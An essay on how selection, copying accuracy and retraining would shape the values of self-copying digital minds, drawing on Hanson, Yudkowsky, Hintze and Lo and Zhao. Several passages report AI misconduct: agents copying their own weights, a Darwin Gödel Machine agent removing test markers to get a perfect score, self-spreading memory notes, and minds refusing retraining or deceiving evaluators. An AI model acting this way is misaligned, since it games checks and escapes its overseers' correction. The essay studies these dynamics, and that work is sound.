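Suppose total output is Y = AL^aK^b, where A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital such as machines. In a competitive market the wage is the output that one more worker adds, which here is aY/L. If a is one half, a hundredfold increase in labor with the same capital raises output tenfold and cuts the wage to a tenth. But if capital also grows a hundredfold, and a and b add up to 1, the wage doesn't change. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect wages to approach running costs as natural resources become the limit. Until then, wages could stay well above running costs for some time, and small differences between minds would matter less.

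Critics of the book have questioned each step, and Hanson answered several of them in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Neerav Kingsland suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied that wages would still fall if free copying were as common among emulations as pregnancy is among teenagers. This seems right, since only the willing emulations would multiply. Peter St Onge thought wages would be about ten billion times subsistence because living would be so cheap. But cheap living also makes it worthwhile to create copies for jobs that pay very little, so low living costs alone can't keep wages far above subsistence.

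A more serious difficulty is that copies from the same lineage may not compete with each other. Hanson's essay allows for families that decide centrally how many copies to make, so they can charge more than running costs and recover what they spent on training. AI companies are already in this position, since each controls all the copies of its model and can charge more than they cost to run until a rival offers something as good. Such a company would sell fewer copies than open competition would produce, but they would all still come from one original.

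The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that people would copy only a few minds but disagrees about which. He asks why the originals wouldn't mostly be "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve their employers (Econlib, 2016). In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's remark that, if so, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson answers that docility makes little difference to most of the book. It would matter a great deal to the population's values, however, because both accounts have copies of a few originals filling most jobs, and in Caplan's the whole workforce inherits the originals' submissiveness.

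The book also assumes that emulations arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, since AI agents do a lot of paid work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument about margins also applies to AI agents, but the argument about consent doesn't, because companies copy models without asking for their consent.

### Where the tradeoff comes back

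A copy has all of its original's abilities, but the amount of work it does depends on how much computing power it gets. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, for speeds from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. The money that runs one copy at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand copies at human speed.

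Smith and Fretwell's rule applies again if x is the computing that each copy gets and f(x) is what it earns. If a copy that runs twice as fast earns twice as much, f(x)/x is the same at every speed, so no speed is best. An accountant that spends half its time waiting for clients would gain little from extra speed, so its owner should run more copies at a slower speed. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. A copy's speed, unlike an egg's size, is easy to change later, because a slow copy can speed up whenever someone gives it more hardware.

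The tradeoff also reappears when people choose between models. Suppose a small model costs $5 an hour to run and a larger, more capable one costs $20, so a firm can run four copies of the small model for the price of one large one. If clients pay by the finished tax return, the small model brings in more for the same money as long as each copy finishes more than a quarter as many returns as the large one. An animal can shift from a few large young to many small ones, but a copy of a large model is always as large as its original. The tradeoff is therefore between lineages, and the values of the cheaper model may spread because it is cheap to run. A value could itself make a mind more expensive to run, for example by requiring extra computation to check every decision against an elaborate moral code.

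Training works differently, because people pay for it once and every copy shares it. Becker and Lewis include this kind of cost, which they call a "family good", in a more general version of their model. It depends on the quality of the children but not on their number, as with clothes that one child hands down to the next. Becker and Lewis assume that it matters less than the costs that come with each additional child, but for digital minds it can be the largest cost.

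Suppose that training costs T for each unit of quality, that running a copy costs c, and that a firm has a budget I for the two together:

I = Tq + cn

Suppose also that n copies of quality q produce nq worth of work. The firm does best if it spends half its budget on training and half on running copies. Then n = I/2c, q = I/2T, and output is I²/4cT. If the budget doubles, the firm can afford twice as many copies that are each twice as good, so its output quadruples. In a family that has to pay for quality separately for each child, nq can't exceed I/π, so doubling the budget only doubles that limit.

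So a dollar spent on training still can't be spent on copying, but better training makes each additional copy worth more, and training is worth more when a million copies will use it. Real gains would be smaller than in this example, since training has diminishing returns and fees fall as copies multiply. Even so, a lineage that already has many copies can spread the cost of further training over all of them, while a newcomer has to pay for its training before it has sold anything. This is a second reason, besides the competition over thin margins, to expect a few originals to dominate.

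Training also changes who gets copied. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who turn out very differently from one another, but workers who are all alike. Employers can train many, keep the best one and copy it. All of its copies would inherit whatever values it picked up during training.

The investment eventually loses its value. Hanson thinks that emulations would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and jobs change in the meantime, so some emulations have to keep learning. Hanson estimates that a copy that exists for only one working day costs between a third and a half as much for the same work, but whatever it learns is lost when it ends. A lineage made up entirely of such copies would save money, but its skills would go out of date.

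### Selection on willingness

Suppose there are 1,000 equally good emulated accountants, each with its own machine, and the going rate is $40 an hour. One would accept having copies that earn $21. The other 999 would agree to a copy only if it could earn more than $40. After ten doublings, the willing accountant has 1,024 copies, slightly more than the other 999. After twenty, it has about a million, or 99.9% of the total.

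Hanson describes two limits at which such an expansion could stop. One is a limit of values, where almost no capable mind thinks another copy is worthwhile at the current wage. The other is a limit of subsistence, where copies couldn't cover their costs if the wage fell any lower. Most people today would stop at the first limit, but the few who kept copying themselves would supply the next generation, so Hanson expects the population to move towards the second.

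This changes other values less if willingness was already common. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if a large fraction of people would accept low-wage copies, it takes little selection to get a population that does. If 100 of the 1,000 accountants were willing, the new population could have as many different political and religious views as those 100, but if only one were willing, everyone would end up with all of that accountant's views.

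People might also be willing to be copied for very different reasons. Hanson expects selection to favor those who value life even when it is hard or short, and who regard the end of a brief copy as little worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much. Another commenter in the reading group suggests that egoists would agree easily because they don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. Which group comes to dominate would depend on who is also good at the job.

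In the long run, selection doesn't favor wanting copies for their own sake. If each accountant costs $20 an hour and earns $19, a lineage that keeps adding accountants loses a dollar an hour on each. Hanson expects such lineages to grow for a while and then run out of money. Over many generations, the lineages that invest wherever returns are highest, whether in copies, skills or rest, would win. Having children would be a poor investment, because adults can supply most of what children would and are far cheaper to produce. Hanson nevertheless thinks the wish for children may be the hardest value to change.

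Some commenters propose making each lineage responsible for supporting its own copies, with one vote per lineage and perhaps a basic income. Copying by its neighbours would then not make a cautious lineage poor. But as another commenter replies, lineages that split their income among many copies would still contain most individuals unless such lineages were rare.

When owners decide whether to copy an AI agent, the agent's unwillingness matters only if it affects the work. An agent keeps no wages, so the closest equivalent to demanding higher pay is using computing for its own concerns. If accountant A used 10% more computing than the job needed, its cost would rise from $20 to $22 an hour, eliminating its whole surplus.

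A mind can keep some concerns of its own if it does the job better than its competitors. Hanson guesses that a worker near the top of the range would produce 1.1 or 1.2 times as much as one near the bottom, compared with about twice as much in the United States today. That might leave a typical emulation about two extra hours a day, though Hanson expects most emulations to spend them competing for status. The second accountant's concern for animals could survive in such a market if that accountant were still more productive than the first overall.

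## Exact copying: faster sorting, then no further evolution

The comparison of the two accountants has mostly assumed that a copy of A is exactly like A, which is realistic for a computer file. Copies inherit every difference between A and B in full, so A spreads as fast as its advantage allows. But exact copying creates no new types, so once the fittest existing type has taken over, selection has no differences left to act on.

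In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe things that multiply and perfectly resemble their parents as mere "units of selection". To be units of evolution, they must also sometimes differ from their parents in ways their own offspring inherit.

### How far sorting can go

Sorting is a change in the shares of types that already exist. Cumulative selection is repeated rounds of new variation and selection, which can build traits that no member of the first population had. Exact copying speeds up sorting, as the example of value X showed, but rules out cumulative selection.

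Sorting slows down as it nears its end. If p is A's share and A leaves 1 + s copies for each one that B leaves, the average mind leaves 1 + sp. A's share after one generation is therefore p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), and subtracting p gives the change:

Δp = s × p(1 − p)/(1 + sp)

When s is small, the last bracket is close to 1 and the change is about s times p(1 − p). This product measures how mixed the population is. It is largest when A and B are equally common, and zero when either has disappeared. For a million accountants and an advantage of 1%, the formula gives these figures:

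| A's share | p(1 − p) | Places that A gains from B in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | about 900 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 890 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 98 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A is 1% better at getting copied in every row, but it gradually runs out of B's to replace. Once none are left, only a copying error or an old backup could bring B back.

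Yudkowsky measures selection's contribution in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Narrowing 1,000 originals down to one takes about 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Narrowing all eight billion living people down to one would take about 33. A complex new feature may need hundreds of bits, so sorting alone could not produce one. But 10 bits can still change a population's values completely, because each original already has a full set of values.

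Exact copying also can't combine the strengths of two minds. If one accountant is unusually good at tax law and another at spotting fraud, customers can order more of either, but no copy will be good at both. Sexual reproduction can bring such traits together in one animal, which is why Freitas and Merkle recommend leaving it out of self-copying machines.

### Yudkowsky's argument about error checking

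In his essay on self-copying machines, Yudkowsky also argues that evolution can build complicated things only if copying is accurate but not perfect. DNA has about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. In his example, this is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which a second gene that depends on the first can arise. The makers of a digital machine could eliminate copying errors entirely, so the second gene would never appear.

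A program can detect copying errors with a checksum, a number calculated from a file by a fixed rule. Suppose the file consists of the digits 4, 1, 7 and 2, and the rule is to add them up, giving 14. If the 1 becomes a 3 during copying, the copy adds up to 16, so the computer discards it and tries again. Simple addition would miss two errors that cancel out, such as a 1 that becomes a 3 and a 7 that becomes a 5. The rules in common use are much more reliable. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 10^77 of passing.

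Freitas and Merkle suggest that a checksum could serve as an activation key. A machine with the wrong checksum would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for self-replicating machines in space, uses codes that both detect and repair errors.

Yudkowsky describes a stricter measure proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The makers encrypt the machine's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole text after decryption. An error then produces a machine that doesn't work at all, instead of one that works slightly differently. A reader asked why a checksum, which needs less computing, wouldn't be enough. Another replied that an error might disable the check itself and leave a working mutant, whereas an error in the decryption routine would leave the instructions unreadable.

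A third commenter doubted that such precautions would last, arguing that machines that must keep decrypting their instructions and cannot adapt to new threats would lose to machines without these handicaps. For digital minds, the extra computation is a weak objection, because a checksum needs only one pass through the file for each copy, but the inability to adapt is a more serious one.

Even if some copying errors get through, they may be too small to matter. Yudkowsky points out that the Price equation depends on covariance, not correlation. If a trait hardly varies, its covariance with fitness is tiny, even if the two are perfectly correlated.

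Suppose we could score the accountants' concern for animals, and that each extra point reduces the number of copies made of a mind by 1%. The selection term is then −0.01 times the variance of the scores. If scores typically differ from the average by one point, average concern falls by 0.01 points per generation. If they typically differ by a hundredth of a point, average concern falls by a millionth of a point per generation, which is ten thousand times slower.

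Errors can also spread without any change in the instructions. Yudkowsky calls these "prions", after the misshapen proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom might build arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky imagines that this fault lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The faulty machines would need about 1.3 billion doublings, or 42,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%, but the population would run out of atoms in the visible universe after fewer than 300 doublings.

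A note in an AI agent's memory could act like a prion if it led the agent to write the same note into the memory of every copy it set up. A checksum on the weights would not detect the note, which could also change the demand for copies by far more than one part in 100 million. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for an agent's weights than for its memory and instructions, which change constantly in ordinary use.

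### The error threshold

If copying is inaccurate enough, a type can disappear even though it leaves more copies than any other. The holders of value X left 1.2 copies each, while the others left 0.8. If one copy in three lost the value, X's holders would each leave only 0.8 copies that still had it, the same number that the others leave of their own type. X would then slowly vanish.

The point at which this happens is called the error threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it with two types that copy themselves imperfectly. Each type's replacement rate is the number of copies it leaves multiplied by the fraction that are correct. The type with the higher replacement rate wins in the long run, even if the other leaves more copies in total.

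Suppose one type leaves three copies and another leaves two, but the first type's copies are twice as likely to contain errors. When half of the first type's copies and a quarter of the second's are faulty, each type leaves an average of 1.5 good copies. If error rates rise any further, the second type has the advantage. If something similar happened with values, a simple rule that survives error-prone copying could replace a subtler one that made its holders better accountants.

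The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the threshold in 1971. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, describes Eigen's result as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given rate of mutation. To see where the limit comes from, suppose a mind inherits a document with L sentences, each with a chance u of coming out wrong. The share of perfect copies is (1 − u)^L. If the original type leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants, it lasts only if

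σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly L < ln(σ)/u

If a document is copied 50% more often than its mutants (σ = 1.5), selection can maintain about 40 sentences at one error per hundred sentences, and about 400,000 at one error per million. A good checksum nearly removes this limit, so selection could preserve a set of values of almost any length.

Wilke stresses that the threshold exists even in an infinitely large population, so it isn't caused by bad luck in small ones. It does depend on what the errors do, and the usual calculation assumes that every mutant can still reproduce. Fatal errors can wipe out the whole population. Bull and colleagues treat this as extinction, not error catastrophe, because no sturdier type takes over.

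### Why selection lowers the rate of errors

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced mutation to zero, given that most mutations with any effect are harmful. An animal whose offspring carry fewer of them should have more descendants. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists two opposing forces. A few mutations are beneficial, and a lineage with more mutations acquires them sooner. Greater accuracy also takes time and energy, because a cell has to check and repair its DNA.

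Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis offers another explanation. As errors become rarer, removing a few more brings less benefit, until the benefit is too small to outweigh random changes in how common each type is. Small populations reach this point sooner, so larger populations should have lower mutation rates. The evidence broadly fits this prediction. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports rates two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, though it is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. Mutation rates can also change quickly. In the bacterial experiments of *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, some populations that lacked one of their DNA repair systems evolved lower rates by other means.

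Neither barrier would do much to stop a digital mind. Checking a file takes very little computation. Adding a checksum cuts errors from many to practically none in one step, so a mind doesn't have to improve its accuracy by ever smaller steps. If 5% of a lineage's copies had fatal errors, a rival that copied exactly would leave about 5% more working copies from the first generation on.

Selection can reduce copying errors even when this harms the population's long-term adaptation. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They first let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. The best-adapted populations had about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate could evolve, it fell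 to less than a hundredth of that, and the populations ended up much less fit.

The researchers then let programs with the best long-run mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the programs that never mutated drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. They won because none of their offspring were worse than the parent, but they could no longer improve.

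This happened because the organisms usually had to get worse before they could get better. Mutation rates evolved to nearly the best level in a simplified setting where every step towards the best design was an improvement, but they fell far below it when the organisms had to pass through a wide range of bad designs first. A lower rate also delayed the next useful mutation, which gave an even lower rate time to spread.

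### Hintze's self-replicating language models

In November 2026 Hintze published experiments that test much of this theory on language models. Earlier research had shown AI agents copying their own weights and starting the copy. Because the copy is exact, Hintze concludes that such an agent can replicate but cannot evolve.

Hintze therefore built models that inherit a short computer program instead of weights. When given the prompt "Let there be life!", the parent model writes the program from memory. A computer then runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to write the same program. The parent picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes writes a wrong one, and its offspring inherit the mistake.

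The first such program was 1,791 characters long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the model's 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mistake in the others was fatal, since almost any change breaks a program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, mistakes in the comments did no harm, and later generations inherited those mistakes.

In the main experiment, Hintze deliberately started a population of 100 from a model that copied badly. It learned slowly, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same computing budget and used part of it for its own training and the rest to make offspring. Hintze then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

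The population nearly died out in the first three generations after the start, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. It recovered because of two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two of the 48 lines that set the models' size and training. The first mutation made the network wider, and 12 of its carrier's 21 offspring were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second made the network learn faster and raised this to 21 of 25. All 88 models that still worked in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

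Hintze gave no direct reward for accurate copying, but copying still became more accurate because models that copied badly left few working offspring. This improvement also cut off most new variation. About 94% of offspring differed from their parent at the start, and only 8% did by the end.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out one generation later.

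#### What happened to the rest of the text

Hintze also followed single lineages whose programs carried extra content. One lineage carried a short story that had no effect on reproduction. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, and its meaning drifted steadily from the original. Another lineage carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

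A third lineage carried instructions for a simple game, in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Here Hintze did select for the score. The lineage started out playing no better than chance and played perfectly after 107 steps. It improved so quickly because its program contained a mechanism that varied the 64 letters controlling the game while copying everything else fairly accurately. But even this mechanism decayed when a mutation at step 97 left it unable to write three of the twelve letters it used.

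If minds copied themselves this imprecisely, any value that made no difference to reproduction would gradually disappear. Exact copying instead preserves such values for as long as the lineage lasts. The accountant's concern for animals would stay equally strong in every generation of its copies.

#### Weights that mutate

Evolution might still be possible if a model copied its own weights and changed a few at random. Hintze tried this with networks of 10,761 weights, again using the block-catching game. At each of four mutation rates, 100 populations of 100 models ran for up to 5,000 generations.

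The surviving models handled an average of 57% to 60% of the falling blocks correctly, whatever the mutation rate, which was only slightly better than their ancestor's 50%. Random changes broke the copying program more often than they improved the play. At the highest mutation rate, where each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, most populations died out.

Twelve other populations at that rate survived by ceasing to mutate. In each, a mutation inserted two characters that turned the rest of the line of code that changed the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it. Models with this change took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations, and after that nothing changed. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that trial died out.

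#### Teaching a larger model

The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters. Hintze trained a new model of the same design on text the parent had generated. After two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of its offspring had a working copy of the program, but the child kept only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. It best retained the facts its parent had been most confident about. If values behaved like facts, reproduction by teaching would preserve the strongest values and lose rare or uncertain ones.

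Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better-taught children would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A model this small also couldn't have written the program itself. The smallest model that wrote a working one had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many.

### An earlier experiment with self-replicating networks

In Hintze's populations, models reached a mutation rate of zero by disabling a line of code. An earlier experiment suggests that evolution would not lower the rate all the way to zero if accurate copying had a disadvantage. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network inherited a 100-bit string that described its design. It had to learn from scratch both to copy such strings, including its own, and to recognise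 handwritten digits. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring.

At first the networks made between two and seven errors each time they copied their string. By the last 500 generations the average was 0.04, a 175-fold reduction that corresponds to about 96% exact copies, but the rate never reached zero. The bit strings also determined how each network divided its training between copying and recognising digits, so greater accuracy in one task meant less in the other. Some successful mutations reduced copying errors by 2% to 13% while lowering accuracy with digits by less than 0.1%.

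A mutation in generation 805 did the reverse. It moved a layer of the network from copying to recognising digits, which improved accuracy from 93% to 96% but raised the number of copying errors from less than 0.02 to 5.5.

Unlike Hintze's programs, the bit strings tolerated errors fairly well. Shvartzman and Ram had trained a separate network to translate the strings into computer code, and most small changes did little harm. Over the experiment, 24 mutations spread to every network. So selection for accuracy did not prevent adaptation here, at least while copying was still imperfect.

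These networks had to learn to copy, much as an organism has to build its own repair enzymes. A digital mind that reproduces by copying a file doesn't have to learn this, so the frozen populations are probably a better guide to how it would evolve.

### What such small models can show

None of the evolving models in either study had values. Most of Hintze's models had between about ten thousand and a million parameters and learned little besides their own program. The models can show that selection favors accurate copying without anyone intending it, that a lineage can lose the ability to evolve, and that text with no effect on reproduction drifts when copying is inexact.

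They are much weaker evidence about how often a change to a capable mind would be fatal. One wrong character usually breaks a program, but a mind whose written instructions say "animels" instead of "animals" would still understand them. Changing a few weights in a model with billions of them might also do less damage than changing a few in a network with 10,761. A larger share of errors could then be survivable, leaving more new variation for selection to act on. Hintze tried only four mutation rates with the full set of populations and leaves open whether a better design could keep evolving.

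The frozen populations also stopped evolving by accident. A capable mind might decide to do so.

### Whether a mind would choose exact copies

Hintze raises this question but has no experiment that could answer it. A mind that cares about its work, its family or the welfare of animals would usually have a reason to want exact copies, because they would keep promoting the things it cares about. Hintze ends the paper by asking any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve, partly because, after enough generations, its descendants would no longer be the same mind.

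A digital mind that copied itself exactly would give up the chance of a helpful error. In a stable world this is a small loss, since most errors do harm. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that a population already suited to its surroundings gains little from further variety, but that a higher mutation rate can benefit a population whose surroundings have changed. For example, exact copies of a digital accountant would remain well suited to their work while the tax laws stayed the same, but further exact copying would not adapt them to new laws.

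But a digital mind would not have to wait for a lucky error. It could study the new laws, or its owner could retrain it, and its copies would inherit the result. Hintze did not test reproduction in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on a text that it also passes on. Such training might change the copy's values along with its skills. A mind that wanted to keep its values might refuse the training, but if a rival lineage accepted it and learned the new laws, customers would stop ordering exact copies of the mind that refused.

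## Variation from learning and deliberate redesign

An exact copy is identical to its original only at the moment of copying. Suppose a firm makes two exact copies of a digital accountant in January and rents one to a charity and the other to a casino. By December, each has a year of notes about its client, the charity has twice rewritten its copy's instructions, and the casino has paid for extra training in gambling law. The firm now has two different minds to copy from, and selection can act on the differences between them just as it could on copying errors.

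### Which changes a copy inherits

A copy of a digital mind starts with the changes its original had acquired by the time of copying, provided they are in a part that gets copied. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals could inherit changes their parents acquired during life. His idea works well for software, although a blacksmith's children are not born with the strong arms that come from years of hammering.

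| What changed | Where the change is | Do later copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner trained the mind further | Weights | Yes, if they use the new weights |
| A client rewrote its job description | Instructions | Only if the owner copies the instructions |
| It took notes on past work | Memory | Only if the owner copies the memory |
| A client corrected it in conversation | The current session | No, unless something saves the correction |
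| An emulation lived through another year | The simulated brain | Yes, with everything else in that brain |

Existing copies don't inherit anything, so the charity's accountant doesn't acquire what the casino's accountant learns. But the firm can send every running copy the same update, which no animal can do for its grown offspring.

Later experience can also undo an inherited lesson. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that often has to choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule. The agent counts how often each choice has earned a reward, and its copies inherit its habits. Suppose the agent is an accountant that must never show one client another client's books, and people never reward it for breaking this rule. If it starts out equally likely to keep or break the rule, its chance of breaking it after n cases is 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after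 100 cases.

Suppose the firm then trains this accountant with an automatic scorer that rewards only finished work. Every case now counts in favor of breaking the rule, and after another 100 cases the accountant breaks it half the time. Someone who checks one decision per case will probably see a breach much sooner, within the first 12 cases. If the accountant had started with 1,000 lessons in keeping the rule instead of 100, it would take 1,000 cases to reach the same rate, but the checker would probably see a breach within 37. If 100 copies of that accountant were at work and someone checked them all, a breach would be likely within about four cases.

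An agent that forgets is even easier to change. If each new case moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever earned the reward, seven cases that reward breaking the rule are enough to make it break the rule at least half the time, however long it had kept the rule before. Language models don't learn by keeping such a count, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Because of forgetting, a lineage's most recent training can affect its values more than everything its ancestors went through.

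### Lo and Zhao's comparison of three mechanisms

Learning matters most when the right behaviour is rare. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare a population that can adapt only through selection with one whose members also learn and one whose members also try out several versions of themselves.

Their model fits a stylised version of the accountants. Suppose that in each tax season the authorities either accept bold deductions from everyone or reject them from everyone. The accountants have to guess which, and customers then order m copies of each accountant that guessed right and none of the others. An accountant inherits a probability f of being bold, and boldness succeeds with probability p. Over many seasons, the logarithm of a lineage's size grows at an average rate of

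ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is largest when f equals p. A single accountant would do better to choose the likelier option every time. But if the whole lineage did so, it would leave no copies after the first season in which the other option was the right one.

Now suppose that new rules raise the chance that boldness succeeds from 0.5 to 0.8. Accountants that are still bold half the time fall behind those that are bold 80% of the time by

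Δ = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, this is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It has the same effect on the logarithm of the odds as a selection advantage of 21%.

#### Selection alone

If one accountant in a million already has the new best behaviour, it takes about 72 generations on average (ln(1,000,000)/0.193) to spread to half the population. If no accountant has it, selection can never produce it, because the model leaves out random mutation.

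#### Inherited learning

Suppose next that the other accountants learn, closing a fraction λ of the distance between their behaviour and the best one in each generation, and that their copies start from there. With λ = 0.5, the probability of being bold rises from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.725, 0.763, 0.781 and 0.791. The population comes within 0.01 of the best behaviour in five generations, compared with about 89 under selection alone. This speed doesn't depend on how rare the best behaviour was at the start, or on whether anyone had it at all.

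#### Search among variants

In the third case, each agent first generates n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random part of the distance, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before. With λ and ρ both at 0.5, a single variant reduces the distance remaining after each generation from 50% to about 37% on average. Each additional variant helps less, and even an unlimited number would leave 25%.

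Lo and Zhao measure speed by how quickly the loss of growth shrinks in the long run. At a rate of r, the loss falls by a factor of e^r per generation.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.39 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 1.39 |
| Selection, learning and search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 2.00 with one variant, at most 2.77 |

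G is the average gain from the best variant, measured as the fall in the logarithm of the distance. The factor of 2 appears throughout because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter.

Lo and Zhao simulate a milder case, in which the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and learning closes only a tenth of the distance to it per generation. Removing 99% of the loss took 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, and about 6 with learning and one variant.

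Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 17.5% in the accountants' case. Slower learning can even hold the population back in the long run, because learners that keep improving are harder to displace.

For the same reason, selection has very little effect when learning is fast. With λ = 0.5, the type that started at one in a million typically ends up at only about 1.3 in a million. Nearly every accountant now behaves as selection would have favored, but almost none descend from the accountants that behaved that way from the start.

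### Learning towards the wrong target

All this assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Lo and Zhao also find that agents approach a wrong target just as quickly as a right one. Searching among more variants brings them to the wrong target sooner.

Suppose the firm's test rewards accountants for being bold 70% of the time, when 80% would be best. With λ = 0.5, they come within one percentage point of 70% in five generations, and their test scores improve throughout. Any accountants that stayed at 80% would still have an advantage, since customers copy whichever accountants guess right, but Δ is now only 0.026. Starting from one in a million, they would need about 540 generations to make up half the population.

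If the test were wrong by one percentage point, they would need about 45,000. A small error does less harm per generation than a large one, but selection takes far longer to correct it. If the firm retrained every accountant, including the few that had it right, there would be no correct accountants left for selection to spread.

Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. Its developers wanted the agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

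### Changing values without selection

The same reasoning applies to values, except that a change in values may go uncorrected, whereas a bad habit in doing taxes eventually shows up in a bad tax season.

Suppose 80% of the firm's accountants care about animals. Slaughterhouses complain that accountants are refusing their work, so the firm retrains the accountants until none refuse, and as a side effect they stop caring about animals. The share that cares falls from 80% to zero. If every accountant leaves the same number of copies, the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. The firm could just as easily have trained the remaining 20% to care instead.

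When somebody can retrain a whole population of digital minds, the population's values depend more on the standard used to judge changes than on which minds leave the most copies. In this example, the firm judged changes by the number of complaints, and nobody there had to hold any view about animals.

People also have to keep applying whatever standard they choose. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, checking AI behaviour takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits. People who leave the checking to others therefore do better than those who do it, and over time there may be too few checkers.

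The designers may also be AI systems. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people control the computing resources but not the design of each program's successors. Random mutations in DNA are small and can reverse, whereas redesign in this model never returns to an earlier program. Average fitness doesn't have to rise, since a program could design a worse successor, which could then design an even worse one.

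That changes if every program has at least a certain chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, it then converges to the highest level that any reachable design has. Exact copying ends evolution when it is the only way to reproduce, but it can help when other programs are experimenting, because it preserves the best design found so far. But if misleading the evaluators wins a program resources beyond those its real ability earns, selection favors deception as well as ability.

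### Descent and imitation among real models

Deliberate changes leave a recognisable pattern in a family tree. On Hugging Face, sibling models tend to differ from their parent in the same way, and Laufer and colleagues measured this trait by trait. They could compare a model's licence with its parent's in about 320,000 cases, and the licence had changed in 15% of them. Of those changes, 84% fit a single ordering, roughly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, whereas random choices would go in each direction about equally often. Some developers apparently loosened the terms even though the parent's licence didn't allow it.

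The recorded task changed between parent and offspring in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Models that listed many languages tended to have offspring that listed only a few, usually including English. A parent's documentation was about twice as long as its offspring's.

A change between parent and offspring counts as part of the transmission term, not selection. Permissive licences could become more common on Hugging Face even if the models that have them leave no more offspring than the rest. Values could change in the same way. If all models began with a particular value, 15% of those that still had it lost it in each generation of adaptation, and nobody restored it, 44% would have it after five generations, the number spanned by IBM's family of 147 models. The real rate could be far higher or lower, because losing a value is not much like changing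 a licence.

A model can also pick up traits from a model that isn't its parent, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an example that another team reported in 2025. A developer tells one model, the teacher, to love cats and has it write lists of three-digit numbers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. After training, some students name cats as their favorite animal much more often than they did before, although the lists contain only numbers.

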